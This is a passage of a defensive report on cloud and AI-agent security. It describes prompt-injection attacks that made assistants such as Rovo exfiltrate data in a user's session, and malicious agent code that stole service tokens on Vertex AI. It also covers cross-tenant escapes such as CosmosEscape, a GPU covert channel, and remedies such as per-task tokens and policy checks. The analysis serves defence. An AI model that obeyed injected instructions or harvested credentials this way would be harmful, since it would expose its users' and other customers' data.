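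An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. Hardy's user had to find one option that the compiler handled unsafely. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language and reads untrusted documents in the same language, so any sentence in a claim form might work as an instruction.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports a case that the data-security company Varonis published in August 2026. Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, can read a customer's project records, internal documents, and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. A web link could place text in Rovo's chat, so if an employee clicked an attacker's link, Rovo followed the attacker's instructions in the employee's logged-in session, without a warning or a request for confirmation. It could collect internal material and use its own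 web-research agent to post it outside the company. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

The attacker in that case needed no access to the company's systems, because Rovo used the employee's access. The attack on ChatGPT through a shared package store exploited the same weakness by making ChatGPT fetch email through the victim's Gmail connection.

### Unit 42's malicious agent on Vertex AI

For *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and ran it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. They gave the agent a malicious tool that, whenever someone called the agent, queried the metadata service and returned the answer, which contained an access token for the agent's default identity.

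The researchers used this token to list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file. Google, not the researchers, had assigned these permissions to the agent's default identity.

The token also gave access to some of Google's private repositories. The deployment logs contained the names of the service's core container images, and the researchers downloaded several. They could also list other restricted images they had not known about. Ordinary customer accounts could not open these repositories, so Google had evidently given the default identity special access.

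Google runs each deployed agent in a "tenant project", which it manages and dedicates to that deployment. The token also gave Unit 42's researchers access to the storage in that project, where they found the agent's code, saved as a pickle file, and a build file that named some of Google's internal storage. Google's systems denied them access when they tried to open a restricted bucket named in the build file. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI, which overstates what Unit 42 demonstrated.

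The token's OAuth scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. The scopes alone did not give access to Workspace data, because the default identity had no permission to read it. Unit 42 still considers them a hidden risk because customers could not edit them and a later grant of permission could make them usable.

Changing Google's images would have been more serious than reading them, because other customers' agents might run an altered image. Google told Unit 42 that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from changing production images. Unit 42 accepted this but does not describe testing it.

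The study did not show access to another customer's data. An attacker would first have to get malicious code into an agent, perhaps by publishing a useful-looking agent for developers to download and deploy.

### What a token can open

A request to Google Cloud has to pass two tests. The token's scope must cover the service, and the identity's role must cover the resource. If *S* is the set of services in the token's scopes, and *R* is the set of actions and resources that the identity's roles allow, then a request to perform action *a* on resource *r* in service *s* can succeed only if

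*s* ∈ *S* and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *R*.

An administrator can also add a rule that refuses a request which passes both tests.

Published findings include a failure to meet each part of this rule. In Unit 42's study, the scope covered Gmail, but the identity had no permission there. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found the reverse in *Double Agent*, a study from the security company XM Cyber. They obtained a token for an identity whose role allowed it to create tokens for other service accounts, but the request failed because the token's scope did not cover the service that creates them.

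Suppose the insurer's project has 40 buckets, and one of them holds claims documents. The table compares the default identity with a custom one that can read only the claims bucket. Both use tokens with the same broad scopes.

| Request | Scope covers the service? | Default role covers it? | Custom role covers it? | Who succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claims document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
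| Read a personnel file in another bucket | Yes | Yes | No | Default identity only |
| Read an employee's Gmail | Yes | No | No | Neither |

The custom identity puts 39 of the 40 buckets out of reach, but it could reduce harm by a much smaller proportion. If the claims bucket holds medical reports on 500,000 people, it may be the most sensitive of the 40. A prompt injection in one person's claim could still make the agent open everyone else's, because the role covers the whole bucket.

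### Earlier findings on Vertex AI

Unit 42 had found similar problems in 2024. In *ModeLeak*, its researchers started with permission to create a custom training job, which runs customer-supplied code. The job ran under a Google-managed identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, which could read, change and delete the contents of all the project's storage buckets and open all its BigQuery tables. A junior developer allowed to train one model could therefore have reached all that data.

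The researchers also deployed a malicious model, which they made by altering an ordinary model's container image so that it would connect back to them. The model's identity had only read access, but that was enough to list the Kubernetes clusters that served the project's models, obtain credentials for those clusters and download the images of every deployed model. They also copied adapters for language models from storage, although Google's console did not let customers export those models. All the models were in the researchers' own test project. Google fixed both problems.

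In January 2026, two months before Unit 42's second study, Shparaga and Hasson reported two more routes. One required permission to update an existing agent. They hid a remote connection in a currency-conversion tool, and when someone next used the tool, the researchers gained the agent's default identity, which could read users' chats, the agent's stored memories and the project's storage. An attacker did not need storage permissions to upload the code, because Vertex AI accepted it from a public bucket in any account.

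The other route required less initial access. Vertex AI can run Ray, a system for spreading large computing jobs over a cluster of machines. A person with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get full administrator control of the cluster's main machine. From there, Shparaga and Hasson took a token that let them read and write data in storage and BigQuery.

That token belonged to the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity from the 2024 training job. Despite any changes Google made after ModeLeak, the identity evidently still had broad access to customers' data more than a year later.

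### Dialogflow: narrow permission, shared machine

A permission limited to one agent offers little protection if that agent shares a runtime environment with others. Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots, lets developers add Python code in sections called Code Blocks. An administrator can give a developer permission to edit only one chatbot, but Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) found that someone with this permission could take control of other chatbots in the same project.

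All the project's chatbots that used Code Blocks ran their code in one shared environment. A Python file there prepared and executed each block, and the blocks had permission to overwrite it. Varonis wrote a block that replaced the file with an altered copy. The copy handled every message to every affected chatbot and had access to the conversation's full history. It could send conversations to an attacker and make a chatbot ask users to enter their passwords again.

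The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the developer's console would look normal while the altered file kept running. Google's logs did not record the overwriting. The shared environment could also connect freely to the internet, even if the customer had set up Google's controls meant to keep data within a protected group of services.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker already needed editing rights. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this limits the realistic attackers to a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. Varonis tested only its own environment and knows of no real attack. It reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June.

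The table puts these findings beside Unit 42's 2026 study. All of them concern data within one customer's project, apart from Google's own images.

| Finding | What the attacker needs first | What they could reach | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak, training job | Permission to create a job | All the project's buckets and BigQuery tables | Fixed |
| ModeLeak, malicious model | A victim who deploys the model | The project's other models and adapters | Fixed |
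| XM Cyber, agent update | Permission to update an agent | Chats, memories and storage | "Working as intended" |
| XM Cyber, Ray | The read-only Viewer role | Reading and writing in storage and BigQuery | "Working as intended" |
| Unit 42, 2026 | Malicious code in a deployed agent | All the project's buckets and some private Google images | Revised documentation and a changed deployment process |
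| Varonis, Dialogflow | Permission to edit one chatbot | Conversations of other chatbots in the project | Fixed |

### Is a documented default a vulnerability?

Google told XM Cyber that the services were working as intended, but passed the report to its product team. After Unit 42's study, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default identity with a service account of their own. Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), called broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design".

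Google has a reasonable case for its position. It had documented the access by July 2025, and customers could choose a different identity. A managed service has to read some customer data to work. If the default identity could read nothing, many developers would see errors on their first attempt, and some would respond by granting a role even broader than the current default.

But customers can be responsible only for settings that they can understand and change. Unit 42 found that customers could not edit the default scopes, so those using the defaults could not follow its advice to restrict them. Customers also did not control the repositories holding Google's private images. An administrator who gives someone a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect it to lead to write access. The name is misleading even if another page lists the service agent's permissions.

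Google's argument is therefore strongest for the read access to storage, which it documented and customers could avoid. Even so, treating a broad default as the customer's responsibility means that each customer has to learn about the problem and correct it separately, and those who never read the documentation stay exposed. Google treated the Dialogflow flaw, by contrast, as a vulnerability and fixed the service for everyone.

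### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

An outside supplier can hold excessive access too. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of sales and support requests. Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which described the campaign that month in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later said the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

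Drift held hundreds of tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, so one theft exposed all those customers. The attackers did not need a prompt injection or a flaw in Salesforce. Each token opened only the account of the customer that had granted it, so Salesforce's tenant isolation worked as designed.

The attackers also searched the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords they could use to get into other systems. People sometimes paste these credentials into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied data and replaced them. A customer could have reduced such losses by not letting a sales chatbot read support cases, if the integration didn't need them.

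Okta, a company that sells login systems, reported that attackers tried to use its stolen token and failed. The token was genuine, but Okta allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved internet addresses, and the attackers were not using one.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The simplest remedy for a broad default is a custom service account with only the permissions the agent needs. For the insurer, this reduces the number of buckets the agent can read from 40 to one. It would probably also have kept Unit 42 out of Google's private images, since ordinary customer accounts couldn't access those repositories. Malicious code could still steal the custom account's token, but the token would give access to fewer resources.

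The account does not solve the confused deputy problem. If a developer can change the agent's code but can't read the claims bucket, they can add code that reads it for them. The insurer should therefore treat permission to update an agent as equivalent to having all the agent's permissions, and grant it to few people.

Google now offers a separate identity for each agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that, by default, such an agent can access its own logs, sessions, memories and sandboxes, and call a model. It does not list the project's storage buckets among the default permissions. Google Cloud says that, unlike service accounts, these identities are not shared between programs by default, and developers can't create long-lasting keys for them.

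Customers have to turn on agent identity when they deploy an agent. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* still recommended the feature only for test environments. The September 2026 version omits that warning. An agent deployed without agent identity still runs under a service agent or a service account.

Separate identities also make attacks easier to investigate. If the insurer turns on logging, it can see which agent opened a file. When the agent acts for a claims handler, the log also records the handler's identity.

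### Tying a token to a place, a user and a task

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but Unit 42's tool could collect a new token whenever someone called the agent.

Google's agent identities use tokens tied to a certificate in the agent's own environment, so an attacker who copies a token and tries it elsewhere gets an error. The protection wouldn't stop malicious code inside the agent from sending the same requests. Customers can also turn it off so that agents can share tokens, though Google strongly discourages doing so.

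A token can also limit the agent to the user's permissions. The agent would exchange the claims handler's login for a temporary token that gives access only to what that handler can open. The storage service could then refuse a request for another region's files, regardless of what the agent had read in a claim form.

The Rovo case shows why limiting an agent to its user's permissions is not enough. Rovo acted in the employee's own session and read only what the employee could read, so a token tied to that employee would have allowed the same theft.

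The insurer could narrow access further by using a token for each task. When its agent starts work on a claim, a separate program could issue a token that opens only that claim's folder and expires after ten minutes. A prompt injection could then expose one claim, compared with 500,000 under the custom service account. The program needs broad access to issue the tokens, so it has to be simple, and it must take the claim's number from the insurer's work queue. If it accepted the number from the agent, a prompt injection could make the agent request a token for a different claim, and the program would become another confused deputy.

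### Checking each action

Access tokens control which resources an agent can open, but they are less suited to rules about particular actions, such as how much money it can send and to whom. A policy program can check each tool call before it takes effect.

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, is a widely used test for defences of this kind, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. One defence had the model choose its tools after reading the user's request but before reading any outside data, and blocked all other tools afterwards. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut the share of successful attacks from more than half to about 7%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than it did without the defence.

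The defence fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. An agent told to carry out the instructions in an email, for example, has to read the email before it can choose its tools. The defence also can't block an attack that needs only the tools the task requires, which was the case in 17% of the security tests. The claims agent is exposed to such attacks because it needs the payment tool to pay legitimate claims.

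Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed *Progent* to control both whether an agent can use a tool and how. A developer writes rules about the tool's inputs, and ordinary software enforces them outside the model. The insurer could allow a payment only if the recipient matches the claimant on file and the amount is below £2,000. If a prompt injection caused the agent to try to pay someone else, the software would refuse the call.

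With hand-written rules, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero while largely preserving task success. Having a language model write the rules for each request saved work but let a few attacks through. These results are strong evidence that fixed rules can stop attacks that depend on forbidden actions, but weaker evidence of how well they would work at a real company, where the developer has to write rules for tasks and attacks that nobody has listed.

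A payment can also satisfy the rule when the claim is false. For example, if a hidden instruction makes the agent approve a false £1,500 claim from the real policyholder, the payment meets both conditions.

### Asking a person

Human approval can catch some of these cases, but only if reviewers have few enough requests to read. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 claims a day and makes five tool calls for each. Approving all 15,000 calls at ten seconds each would take almost 42 hours a day, and nobody can judge a medical claim in ten seconds. If only 2% of claims require approval, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the 60 and finish in five hours.

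The reviewer also needs information the agent did not write. A hijacked agent can describe a false claim convincingly, so the approval screen should show the original documents and take the recipient's details directly from the insurer's records.

Changes to an agent's code should also require a second person's approval. In the Dialogflow attack, the malicious Code Block had to run only once, and the attacker could then restore the original, so anyone who inspected the chatbot afterward might have found nothing. A second person reviewing the change before it ran could have seen the block that overwrote the file.

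The table compares the remedies in three attacks on the insurer's agent. It covers a setup where the policy program and the approval step sit between the agent and its tools, and the agent also has a token it can use directly.

| Remedy | Prompt injection in a claim form | Theft of the agent's token | Malicious change to the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom service account | Limits reading to the claims bucket | Limits reading to the claims bucket | Limits reading to the claims bucket |
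| Token tied to the agent's environment | No effect | Blocks use elsewhere | No effect |
| Token for one claim | Limits reading to that claim | Limits reading to that claim until the token expires | Limits reading to claims handled during the attack |
| Policy on each tool call | Blocks forbidden calls | No effect if the thief calls the service directly | No effect if the code calls the service directly |
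| Human approval | Depends on the reviewer | No effect if the thief calls the service directly | No effect if the code calls the service directly |

The insurer could close the gaps in the last two rows by keeping the credentials in the policy program and giving the agent none. The agent could then reach storage and payments only through that program.

### The cost of keeping permissions narrow

Narrow permissions need ongoing maintenance. If the insurer has 25 agents and each needs six resources, it has 150 permissions to approve and review, instead of the single identity the platform would give it by default. A new tool or a renamed bucket can stop an agent until someone updates its role. There seem to be no published figures for how much staff time this takes, and attack tests such as AgentDojo don't measure it.

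Logs can help administrators find permissions that an agent no longer uses, but a permission needed only for the annual audit also looks unused for most of the year. If an administrator removes it, the agent fails during the audit, and the quickest fix is to grant it broader access than it had before.

Google lets customers grant a role to all the agents in a project or organisation with one command, which saves a good deal of work. It suggests doing this for routine permissions, such as writing logs, but granting access to data separately for each agent. An administrator in a hurry could still use the same command to grant access to storage, and every agent would again be able to read every bucket.

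A central rule can limit an agent's access in case someone grants it too much. Some rules block particular actions whatever the agent's roles allow, and others confine agents to chosen resources. These rules need testing. An example in Google Cloud's documentation is introduced as a rule to stop agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the permissions it lists are for deleting buckets and creating roles. An administrator who copied it would leave agents able to create buckets if their roles allowed it.

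## Which controls keep tenants' data apart, and where do they fail?

Narrow permissions protect the insurer's files from its own agent, but the provider is mostly responsible for protecting them from its other customers. It chooses how strongly to separate customers' programs and what a program can reach if it escapes.

### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and separate machines

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. Ordinary containers send these calls straight to the host's kernel, where a flaw can let an attacker escape the container. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, a program called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry handles the container's calls and can make only a limited set of calls to the host. To escape, an attacker generally has to break the Sentry and then find a flaw in one of the host calls the Sentry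 can make.

MicroVM systems include Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda service, and Kata Containers, which runs Kubernetes pods. An attacker who takes over the microVM's own kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine. That software usually relies on KVM, which is part of the host's Linux kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025) argue in *Goldilocks Isolation* that customers therefore still have to trust the whole host kernel. Both work for Edera, which makes a rival product that doesn't use KVM.

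*Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) examined how much workloads still share by tracing the locks that a kernel uses to stop two programs from changing the same data at once. Two workloads that take the same lock are probably using the same data. The most common points of contact were the kernel's memory allocator and the file system's journal, a record of pending changes to the disk. The study measured interference, not break-ins, but an attacker could also try to exploit data that two tenants share.

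The table shows what stays shared, according to their account, alongside results from speed tests by Moore and Zenla. Docker is the best-known container software. The processor test counts completed calculations per second.

| Method | What tenants still share | Typical failure | Start-up | Processor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | Kernel and hardware | A flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers | 0.57 s | 368 |
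| gVisor | Hardware and limited use of the host's kernel | A flaw in the Sentry combined with one in a permitted host call | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata microVM | Hardware and the host's virtualisation software | A flaw in that software, or a leak through the hardware | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware and the host's virtualisation software | A flaw in that software, or a leak through the hardware | 2.42 s | 184 |
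| Separate machine | The provider's network, storage and control plane | A stolen credential that works on many machines | Not tested | Not tested |

Firecracker's poor processor score probably reflects the test's setup, since Moore and Zenla suspect that the software used to start Firecracker made poor use of its four virtual processors. The start-up times they measured cover the whole container, not only the virtual machine. A provider can hide the start-up delay by starting some machines in advance.

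How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. In the same study, a web-server test took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. But *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents running inside gVisor, reports only 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading files in sequence was 20–40% slower. The slowdown would hardly matter for the claims agent, but it might for a training job that reads millions of files.

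Results for Kata also conflict. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found it the slowest option in nearly all its web-server tests on Arm processors, while Moore and Zenla found it close to Docker. A provider would do better to time its own workloads than to rely on either result.

Separate machines are expensive. Moore and Zenla put the price of a whole AWS machine at more than $4 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, and the smallest virtual machine at less than a cent an hour. The whole machine is far more powerful, so the price gap is smaller for a customer who can keep it busy. The insurer probably can't, but it might still want one for its most sensitive data. In tests in October 2026, OpenAI found communication between separate microVMs on shared hardware.

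### Why graphics processors are hard to share

Most AI workloads need a graphics processor (GPU), and the stronger isolation methods handle GPUs badly. Firecracker's original design left out GPU support to save memory and start faster, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). gVisor supports some GPUs. It blocks container requests it doesn't recognise but forwards the rest to NVIDIA's driver on the host with little checking. If the driver mishandles a forwarded request, the host is about as exposed as it would be with an ordinary container. gVisor's *GPU Support* acknowledges this risk and urges users to keep the driver up to date.

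A provider can instead give a virtual machine a whole graphics processor. This feature is still in alpha and off by default in the Kubernetes DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs, according to the driver's *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*. Dedicating a whole processor also wastes capacity if the customer's model is small.

NVIDIA offers several ways to share one processor. With time-slicing, programs take turns. Multi-Process Service runs them at once, but they share memory and cache, and a fatal error in one program stops the others. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls it unsuitable for multiple users for that reason. Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, divides the chip into slices (up to seven on an A100), each with its own computing units, cache and memory. MIG suits small models, and *Flex-MIG* (2025) excludes large language models from its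 scope because they tend to fill a whole processor or need several. gVisor doesn't support the device files that MIG mainly uses, so the two are hard to combine.

Even MIG leaves some parts of the chip shared. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites research showing that slices share a cache of memory addresses. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found another shared part in Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA module that joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor. The module counts how often the graphics processor reads each region of the other processor's memory. After 256 reads, it moves the page to the graphics processor's own memory. All slices draw on one limited pool of counters, so two programs in different slices can use it to send a message:

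1. The receiver reads one of its own pages 254 times, two short of the threshold.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other pages to push the receiver's counter out of the pool. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its page twice more. If the page moves, the counter survived and the bit is 0. If it doesn't, the bit is 1.

The researchers sent about 8,500 bits a second this way, with 1.5% errors, which is enough to send a one-megabyte file in about 16 minutes. But this works only if both tenants are running the attacker's code. An attacker with code in only one tenant learns less. By measuring delays in moving pages, the researchers could identify another tenant's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimate the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average.

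NVIDIA told the researchers it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between its chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink, and they are right, since they ran it between slices of a single module. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, because the side channels did not reveal any of a prompt's wording.

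### Blocking the metadata service

If a customer's code escapes, the provider can still limit what it can access. The obvious first step is to restrict the metadata service, which supplies credentials.

AWS's newer version of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a session token before it can read anything. The reply carrying the token has a hop limit, a number that each forwarding machine lowers by one. The machine that lowers it to zero discards the reply.

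If the limit is 1, a program running directly on the cloud machine receives the reply, because nothing has to forward it. A container with its own virtual network receives its traffic through the host. The host lowers the limit from 1 to 0 and discards the reply, so the container never gets a session token. With a limit of 2, the reply would reach the container with 1 left.

AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* gives a general default hop limit of 1. But some legitimate programs in containers need the metadata service, so AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default of 2 for Amazon Linux 2023 to let them reach it. The limit also has no effect on the older version of the service, which needs no token. Convox's *imds_http_hop_limit*, which documents a hosting platform with a default of 3, therefore tells customers to set the limit to 1 and require tokens.

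Those two settings can still fail. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) tested them on Amazon's container service in three network modes. The settings kept containers from reaching the metadata service in bridge mode, the default, in which the host forwards traffic. In the other two modes, `awsvpc` and `host`, the container is only one hop from the metadata service, so it could still read the machine's credentials. AWS has a separate setting that blocks the metadata address in `awsvpc` mode. In `host` mode, the only setting Latacora found that blocked access also stopped the container from using its own role. Ordinary firewall rules didn't help, because AWS provides the metadata address underneath the customer's network. Engineers should therefore test the block from inside a container in each network mode they use.

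### Closing the network and checking callers

By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod. An administrator can write a rule that denies all connections, then allow the few each workload needs. The insurer's agent might be allowed to reach only its model, the claims database and the payment service. The rules work only if the cluster's network software enforces them, and Kubernetes accepts them without an error even if that software doesn't.

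An allowed connection can lead to a service that holds other customers' data. For instance, Hugging Face's build environment needed the shared registry, and ChatGPT's containers needed the package store. Such a service has to identify the customer making each request and restrict access to that customer's data. Replicate's queue required a password, but a single login gave access to every customer's requests.

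Encryption can add another barrier if each tenant's data has its own key. A separate key for each container's disk would have made the leftover data on Cloudflare's servers unreadable to the next customer. But somebody has to issue the keys, and a program that can obtain all of them is a more valuable target than any single customer's database.

### CosmosEscape: one key for every database

Microsoft had such a program in its Cosmos DB database service. In July 2026, Wiz's *CosmosEscape* described how the company's researchers started with a query to their own database and obtained a key that could open every database on the service.

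Customers can query Cosmos DB in Gremlin, a language for data about connections, such as who knows whom. The service translated each query into program code and ran it with restrictions. The researchers found that a query could get past the restrictions by using .NET reflection, a feature that lets a running program inspect and call other code. They could then run any command on the gateway, a server that handles many customers' queries.

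Customers' databases were on other machines, so the gateway fetched an account's primary key when it needed to open that account's database. It fetched the keys with a signing key that worked for every account in every region. Anyone with the signing key could use it from the public internet to fetch any customer's primary key, then read and change that customer's data. The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, which an attacker could search for a particular company.

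Closing an account to the internet didn't help, because the researchers controlled the gateway that enforced network restrictions. Replacing a primary key wouldn't have helped either, because an attacker could have used the signing key to fetch the new one. An attacker could also have reached databases behind Microsoft's own services, including Teams and Copilot.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within two days. Removing the signing key everywhere took until July 2026. Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no activity except the researchers' tests. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) highlights how long the removal took and how little customers could do meanwhile. A customer could have encrypted the most sensitive fields before storing them, using a key Microsoft never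 held. An attacker could then have deleted or overwritten those fields without being able to read them, but the customer would have lost most ways of searching them.

### Searching documents for two tenants

Tenants can also see each other's data if a search is missing one condition. Many AI systems look up relevant documents before answering and give the text to the model along with the question. The search scores each document by comparing a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning with a similar list for the document.

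Suppose the insurer and a rival use the same search service, which stores both companies' documents together. A claims handler at the insurer asks about storm damage to a roof, and the service needs three passages. The best matches are:

| Rank | Owner | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival | Guide to storm claims | 0.94 |
| 2 | Rival | Limits on roof repairs | 0.91 |
| 3 | Insurer | Storm cover wording | 0.89 |
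| 4 | Rival | Approved roofers | 0.86 |
| 5 | Insurer | Roof exclusions | 0.84 |
| 6 | Insurer | Repair price list | 0.80 |

If the service filters after the search, it takes the top three passages and removes the rival's two, leaving one. If it filters before the search, it searches only the insurer's documents and returns three passages.

Filtering afterwards also loads the rival's text into the program serving the insurer, where a bug or careless log entry can expose it. The number of results can reveal information too. If the handler asks about a secret merger and gets no results, she might guess that another customer has several documents about it.

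Fetching more passages before filtering helps only up to a point. If a tenant owns a share *s* of the documents and matches are spread evenly, the service has to fetch about *m*/*s* passages to keep *m*. For a tenant with 1% of the documents, it would have to fetch about 500 passages to keep five.

Filtering first can slow the search or make it miss good matches. Many search indexes work by following links between similar documents, and a filter that excludes most documents can leave few links to follow. A separate index for each tenant avoids this and reduces the harm from a forgotten filter, but thousands of small indexes take more work to run.

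Wherever the filter is applied, the search service has to get the tenant's identity from the verified login. When the handler logs in, the login system issues a signed token that includes her company's name. The search service checks the signature, reads the name and adds the filter itself. The model supplies only the search terms.

If the model also filled in the company's name, a claim form could contain a hidden instruction to search the rival's documents, and the service could not distinguish that request from a real one. When the service takes the name from the token, the same instruction can change only the search words. This still depends on correct labels. If someone uploads the rival's price list under the insurer's name, the filter will return it.

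### What confidential computing protects

All these controls require customers to trust the provider's software and staff. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing as the main versions.

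The customer also needs evidence that the protected machine is running the right software. Attestation provides it:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software loaded into it.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and only then sends the key that unlocks the data.

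Attestation, like a signature on a model, identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. The version of SGLang that leaked Cloudflare customers' text could have passed attestation, because it was the version Cloudflare meant to run.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for graphics processors with its H100 chip. The H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the main processor. It does not encrypt data in its own memory, but protects it by blocking access from the host. The later Blackwell generation can also encrypt traffic between graphics processors.

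In a 2024 benchmark, Phala, which sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown on an H100 of less than 7% for most language-model requests and almost none for large models with long inputs. The delay comes mainly from moving data between the CPU and GPU, so it matters less when the model has more computing to do. A system that constantly moves its cache in and out of the GPU could slow down more. *LLMs in Cloud* adds that encrypted memory makes it harder for a provider to share memory between workloads.

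In 2025 several research groups attacked memory encryption by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 against Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published that October, extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so someone recording the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values. TEE.fail used these patterns to recover attestation keys, which let an attacker sign a convincing report for an unprotected machine. It showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing.

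Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the hardware. That exclusion is reasonable when the threat is other tenants, who never touch the machine. It is less satisfactory for a customer who bought confidential computing because it didn't trust the provider, whose staff have physical access.

### Testing the separation

A provider can look for leaks by planting marker records, fake entries that should never appear outside one customer's data. The insurer's records might include an invented policyholder with an unusual name. If that name turns up in another customer's results, data has almost certainly leaked.

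Markers may miss small leaks. Suppose 1% of the requests in Cloudflare's cache had contained one, and each of the 155 faulty replies had repeated text from one random request, including any marker in it. The chance of at least one marker appearing would have been

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁵ ≈ 79%.

The provider would also have had to search its replies for markers, which some customers might not welcome.

Cross-tenant tests are meant to find faults before customers encounter them. The tester creates two accounts, stores a record in one, and tries to reach it from the other by every available route, including direct requests, searches, exports and shared files. The tester should check the content of each reply, which Cloudflare's tests did not do, and should include extreme inputs, because even a thousand prompts of ordinary length would not have triggered Cloudflare's fault.

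After a breach, logs help establish what happened. Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and says it discovered the July breach by connecting them. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and did in hours what they say would usually take days. They recommend having such a model ready before an incident.

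Replacing credentials regularly limits how long a stolen one works. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. The July intruders gained high-level access in less than a day, so even daily replacement would have been too slow to stop them.

### Reviewing a service with PEACH

In 2022, Wiz published PEACH, a method for reviewing how a cloud service separates its customers. The reviewer lists each interface that customers can use and asks how complex it is, whether customers share it or have separate copies, and what kind of boundary surrounds it. A service that runs customers' code needs a stronger boundary than one that accepts only a date and a number.

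The reviewer then checks how well the provider has built that boundary, using the five headings that give PEACH its name:

- **Privilege**: each tenant's environment has only the permissions it needs.
- **Encryption**: each tenant's data has its own key.
- **Authentication**: each tenant has its own credentials for talking to the control plane.
- **Connectivity**: tenants' environments cannot connect to each other unless the provider has deliberately allowed it.
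- **Hygiene**: nobody has left passwords, logs or unnecessary tools where an intruder could use them.

A review of Cosmos DB would have flagged the Gremlin interface because it turned customers' text into code and ran it on a shared server. The all-purpose signing key would have failed the review's privilege and encryption checks. In its CosmosEscape report, Wiz recommends putting a strong boundary closely around each tenant's code and treating everything inside it as hostile.

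An outside customer rarely knows enough about a provider's design to do the whole review. The insurer could still ask whether any single credential gives access to all customers' data, and how long the provider would need to replace that credential. There seems to be no published evidence on whether services reviewed this way suffer fewer breaches.

### The controls applied to past incidents

The table shows whether each control would have stopped each incident, based on the published attack route. An attacker blocked on that route might have found another. Virtual machines would have protected the host's files from the attack on NVIDIA's toolkit only if the toolkit ran inside them, and the attack would then have exposed the virtual machine's files instead.

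| Incident | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it | Would only have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model at Hugging Face, 2024 | Blocking the metadata service | A node identity that can read few secrets | Logs of a pod using the node's identity |
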